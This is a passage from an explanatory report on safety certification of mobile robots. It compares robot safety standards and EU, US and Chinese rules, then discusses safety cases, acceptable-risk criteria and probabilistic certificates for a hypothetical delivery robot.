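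A performance level can't be converted into a limit on return error, or the reverse, because the first is measured in failures per hour and the second in squared reward points. Neither measures how many people are injured. A certified limit on missed detections is easier to combine with a performance level. If the robot misses someone on at most 1 trip in 20,000 and its stop fails on at most 1 in 2 million, the combined rate is at most about 1 in 19,800. Missed detections account for 99% of that total, so a more reliable stop would hardly change it.

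### Which standard covers which robot?

Most of the standards for particular kinds of robot assume a workplace:

| Robot | Standard | Status | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless warehouse truck | ISO 3691-4 | 2023 edition | Places where people may be unaware of the hazards |
| Industrial arm | ISO 10218 | 2025 edition | The public; hazards from moving around |
| Balancing robot in a workplace | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | The public; homes |
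| Service robot | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; final draft of its revision in June 2026 | Road traffic; delivery robots |
| Delivery robot | IEC 63281-2-2 | Unpublished draft | Passenger transport |

The new edition of ISO 10218 includes rules for people and robots working side by side, which used to be in a separate document. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can verify only a complete application as collaborative. An arm that safely hands over foam blocks may be dangerous when it hands over knives. For the same reason, a risk certificate depends on the robot's operating conditions.

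Existing safety standards leave a gap for humanoids at industrial sites. The truck standard excludes balancing robots, the industrial robot standard doesn't address mobility, and the service robot standard doesn't cover industrial sites, according to the proposal for ISO 25785-1 (BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*). ISO 25785-1 should close that gap, and DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists January 2026 as the start of work on a European version. But the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. For a humanoid in a kitchen, it refers manufacturers to ISO 13482.

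The replacement for the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was awaiting formal approval in June, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers robots that travel at up to 20 km/h. It tells manufacturers to consider whether the data in ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 m/s walking speed, suit elderly people and children. A running child needs a much longer protective distance than that speed implies. The draft has no requirements for robots in road traffic and leaves delivery robots to IEC 63281-2-2.

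The IEC standard is the closest match for the invented robot. IEC's *E-transporters* (2025), the draft that national committees voted on, requires the manufacturer to specify the operating conditions, and an annex classifies junctions, crossings and weather for this purpose. The draft also ties the required reliability of the safety functions to the robot's kinetic energy. Kinetic energy predicts injuries from the impact itself reasonably well, but the crash tests with dummies showed that it predicts injuries from falls poorly. The clause on hazards from the robot's own wrong decisions, the kind that mattered in Tallinn, fills less than one of the draft's 133 pages.

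The draft passed its vote, and IEC's *E-Transporters* gives February 2026 as the date for the next stage. A standards catalogue shows a publication date of 18 August 2026 but still lists the document as unpublished. Another project, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set common rules for industrial and service robots, including robots used around people of any age or ability. In April 2026 it was only a working draft.

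A manufacturer can still build a pavement robot without a dedicated standard by applying ISO 12100 and borrowing from the other standards, but the result depends heavily on the manufacturer's judgment of the risks.

### The European Union

The invented robot has no seat and a top speed of 5.4 km/h, so EU law most likely treats it as machinery and not as a road vehicle. The current machinery law is a 2006 directive, which the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will at no point be able to choose between the two, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Both laws cover what a company may sell, and whether a robot may use the pavement depends on national law.

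For autonomous mobile machines, the Regulation introduces a supervisor who can stop the robot, restart it or bring it to a safe position, according to *The new machinery regulation is published* by the farm-machinery association CEMA. The robot must travel safely, either within physical borders or by detecting obstacles. If its behaviour can evolve, the manufacturer must consider in advance how it might change after the sale, and the control system must keep the robot within its defined task and area. The robot must also record its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

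The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent body to assess only a few kinds of product, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". But the Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, as Cristal Standards (2025) points out. Read literally, the phrase excludes a network with frozen weights, because it no longer evolves. Cristal Standards believes the term covers much more than many engineers assume. If the literal reading is correct, a manufacturer may be able to approve for itself a frozen network that detects pedestrians and triggers the emergency stop.

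The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added its own requirements for machinery. Under an amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Manufacturers could therefore work under the new Machinery Regulation for about eighteen months before the AI requirements apply.

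The AI Act's testing requirement bears directly on certificates. Developers must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, but the Act sets no numerical values for these thresholds. A manufacturer could propose a limit of one harm event in 10,000 trips, but it might also propose a limit on return error. Whoever assesses the robot would need to know that a limit on return error doesn't directly limit how often the robot harms people.

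Whether the delivery robot's navigation policy counts as high-risk depends largely on its official purpose. Under the amended AI Act, software has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, but not if it serves only automation or convenience. A component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, as when a navigation policy sends the robot onto a crossing on a red light. But the policy is high-risk only if it must also undergo an outside assessment, and the Machinery Regulation requires one only for machine learning that ensures a safety function.

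A manufacturer will therefore probably avoid the high-risk rules if the policy handles deliveries and a conventional scanner protects people. The general safety requirements still apply to the whole robot, but the manufacturer checks compliance itself. Splitting the work this way is good engineering in a warehouse, but on a street the policy decides whether to enter a crossing, and the scanner may not detect an oncoming bus in time.

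### The United States and China

American rules for pavement robots mostly limit their weight, speed and number. Washington State's 2019 law allowed robots of up to 120 pounds (54 kg) without cargo, at up to 6 mph. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed up to 550 pounds (249 kg) and 12 mph on pavements. At these limits, a robot in Washington has about 200 joules of kinetic energy and one in Pennsylvania about 3,600, compared with 39 for the invented robot. San Francisco's stricter 2017 rules allowed only tests, at up to 3 mph, with no more than nine robots in the city and a person within 30 feet of each.

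Both states required liability insurance and required robots to yield to pedestrians, but neither set a maximum injury rate. The invented fleet would have met both states' weight and speed limits. Regardless of its safety record, it would have exceeded San Francisco's limit on fleet size and slightly exceeded the city's speed limit.

In February 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented HEIS 2026, a national system of standards for humanoid robots, which the trade publication Robot Today describes in *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users worked on the system. It covers terminology, computing, components, whole robots, safety and ethics, and applications. It also grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5, and the robot keeps that grade wherever it works.

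That differs from ISO 10218 and its American version, published in October 2025, which assess the application. A grade may help buyers compare abilities, but it is a poor guide to harm, because a robot's risk changes with its surroundings and a more capable robot may take on more dangerous tasks. Robot Today concludes that China has already overtaken ISO's work on balancing robots. This seems premature, because a Chinese standards system is normally a framework for many individual standards, and committees still have to write some of them. Those individual standards would contain the limits on falls and contact forces.

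### Where a certificate fits: the safety case

A company can combine a braking test, a failure-rate calculation and a statistical certificate in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. None of these rules provides a way to combine them, but UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists topics that the argument has to address and common mistakes to avoid, but doesn't prescribe a design or set a passing score.

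For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on the pavements of five named districts. The company would divide this into smaller claims until it could attach evidence to each:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches anyone it has detected | Braking tests and a proof of passive safety |
| The emergency stop works when triggered | Failure-rate calculation for level d or e |
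| The robot detects people in its path | Certified limit on missed detections |
| It stays off the crossing on red | Certified limit on red-light crossings, plus tests at confusing junctions |
| Harm is rare in practice | Certified limit on harm events, from supervised trips |
| The company notices when conditions change | Daily monitoring and an expiry date |

Three of the six claims depend on certificates, and each certificate needs an argument that its assumptions hold in those districts and for the current software. A limit on return error would support only the narrower claim that the developers can predict how well a trip will go.

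UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would reveal a false claim after deployment. If the certificate allows one red-light crossing per 10,000 trips and the company logs three, it has to revise the argument and can't dismiss the incidents as bad luck.

The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. A risk certificate leaves less room for that assumption, because the number of flights determines how low a limit on risk thirty harmless years can support. But a certificate can't reveal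 that a claim is missing from the safety case. If nobody thinks of the people inside a bus, for example, the safety case will contain no evidence about them.

### How much risk is acceptable?

"Acceptably safe" also needs a definition. Suppose the invented fleet works in a city of 100,000 people and causes one harm event in 10,000 trips, or 73 a year. If one harm event in 1,000 is fatal, the fleet would kill about one person every 14 years, and the average resident's annual risk of being killed by it would be about 1 in 1.4 million.

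Many people would compare the robot with whatever it replaces. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Delivery robots would be an improvement if they replaced bicycle couriers who would have caused 100 harm events on the same trips, but not if they replaced couriers on foot who would have caused 10. Nobody has reliable figures for either. The comparison can also hide a transfer of risk. Some of the people hurt in bicycle deliveries are the couriers themselves, so robots could reduce total injuries and still injure more pedestrians.

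A fixed limit on each bystander's risk prevents such a transfer. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that no member of the public should face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from an activity imposed on them, and it treated 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A criterion in European railway engineering allows a new system to add only 1 in 100,000 to a person's annual risk of death. The average resident's risk is well below all three figures. Someone who lives beside the depot and meets a hundred times as many robots has a risk of about 1 in 14,000, which satisfies the British limit but not the railway one. Such limits apply only to deaths, so they wouldn't restrict the 73 harm events.

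British law also requires employers to keep risks *as low as reasonably practicable*. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a better sensor costs £500 per robot and would prevent 30 of the 73 harm events each year. Fitting it to 100 robots would cost £50,000, or about £1,700 per harm event prevented in the first year. The company would have to buy the sensor even if it already met every ceiling.

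Manufacturers object that this rule gives them no target to design for. Regulators have to rely on the company's own estimates of costs and benefits. A certificate cannot show that a company has met the rule, because it contains no information about precautions the company chose not to take.

The Health and Safety Executive combines the last two approaches by limiting the risk to any one person and requiring continued efforts to reduce risk below that limit. This suits pavement robots better than a comparison of averages, since most of the people at risk get nothing from the deliveries. But the limit protects them only if the company estimates the risk to the most exposed residents, which a certificate for the average trip doesn't provide.

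### Should the law rely on certificates?

*Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023), a conference draft by a computer scientist and a legal scholar, contains the fullest proposal for mobile robots. Strawn and Sokol propose that regulators use probabilistic guarantees alongside existing tools such as permits and supervised trials. Their example is a safety filter that predicts where people will go, adds margins from conformal prediction, and corrects the robot's planned path. The developer has to choose a permitted failure probability, such as 1%. Much of the appeal is that a regulator can see this number, residents can object to it, and an auditor can check it.

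Strawn and Sokol also argue that companies could disclose the assumptions behind a guarantee without revealing how their software works. Regulators could test robots on standard data sets before granting permits, much as they test human drivers. After a crash, the recorded margins would show what the robot had predicted people would do, which could help settle who was liable. These benefits don't depend on a very low failure probability, because even a certificate that allows a higher one makes a company write down where its evidence came from.

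The example also shows why the number alone isn't enough. The guarantee assumes that the robot doesn't change how people move. Strawn and Sokol defend this assumption for robots that drive cautiously and report little change in their simulations, but experiments with pedestrians who react to the robot show that such guarantees can fall far short. Strawn and Sokol acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if its assumptions fail, and that their simulator is too simple to certify a vehicle for all real driving. The filter's training also satisfies the safety condition only approximately.

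The method also needs a lot of data. It divides the permitted 1% among all the time steps it covers. A 30-minute trip has 18,000 steps, which leaves about 1 in 1.8 million for each. Until the developers have about 1.8 million independent recordings, the method gives an infinite margin and the robot can't move. The fleet would need 900 days to collect them, and the guarantee would still allow the robot to come too close to somebody on 20 trips a day.

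If the law relied on risk certificates, companies would also have a reason to repeat tests until one passed. A policy whose true harm rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test at 95% confidence, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Regulators would have to require companies to register each test before it starts and to report every failure. Regulators would also have to set the operating conditions themselves, because companies could otherwise leave out difficult junctions.

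Strawn and Sokol recommend regulating a robot's components separately, since different suppliers often make them. This would let a city reuse the evidence about a detector for several robots that contain it. But somebody still has to add up the components' failure rates and check that the interactions between components create no hazards.

These problems are good reasons to make a certificate only one of the conditions for a permit, but not to do without numerical risk estimates. A company without a certificate also makes assumptions about its streets and pedestrians, but a regulator is less likely to find out what they are.

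The same certificate should not protect the company in court. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability expressly cover software, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A court has to decide whether a particular robot was defective, and an average over thousands of other trips is weak evidence about that. If a company knew that an illuminated advertisement confused its robots at one junction and kept sending them there, its certificate could still be valid, but bus passengers injured as a result would deserve compensation.
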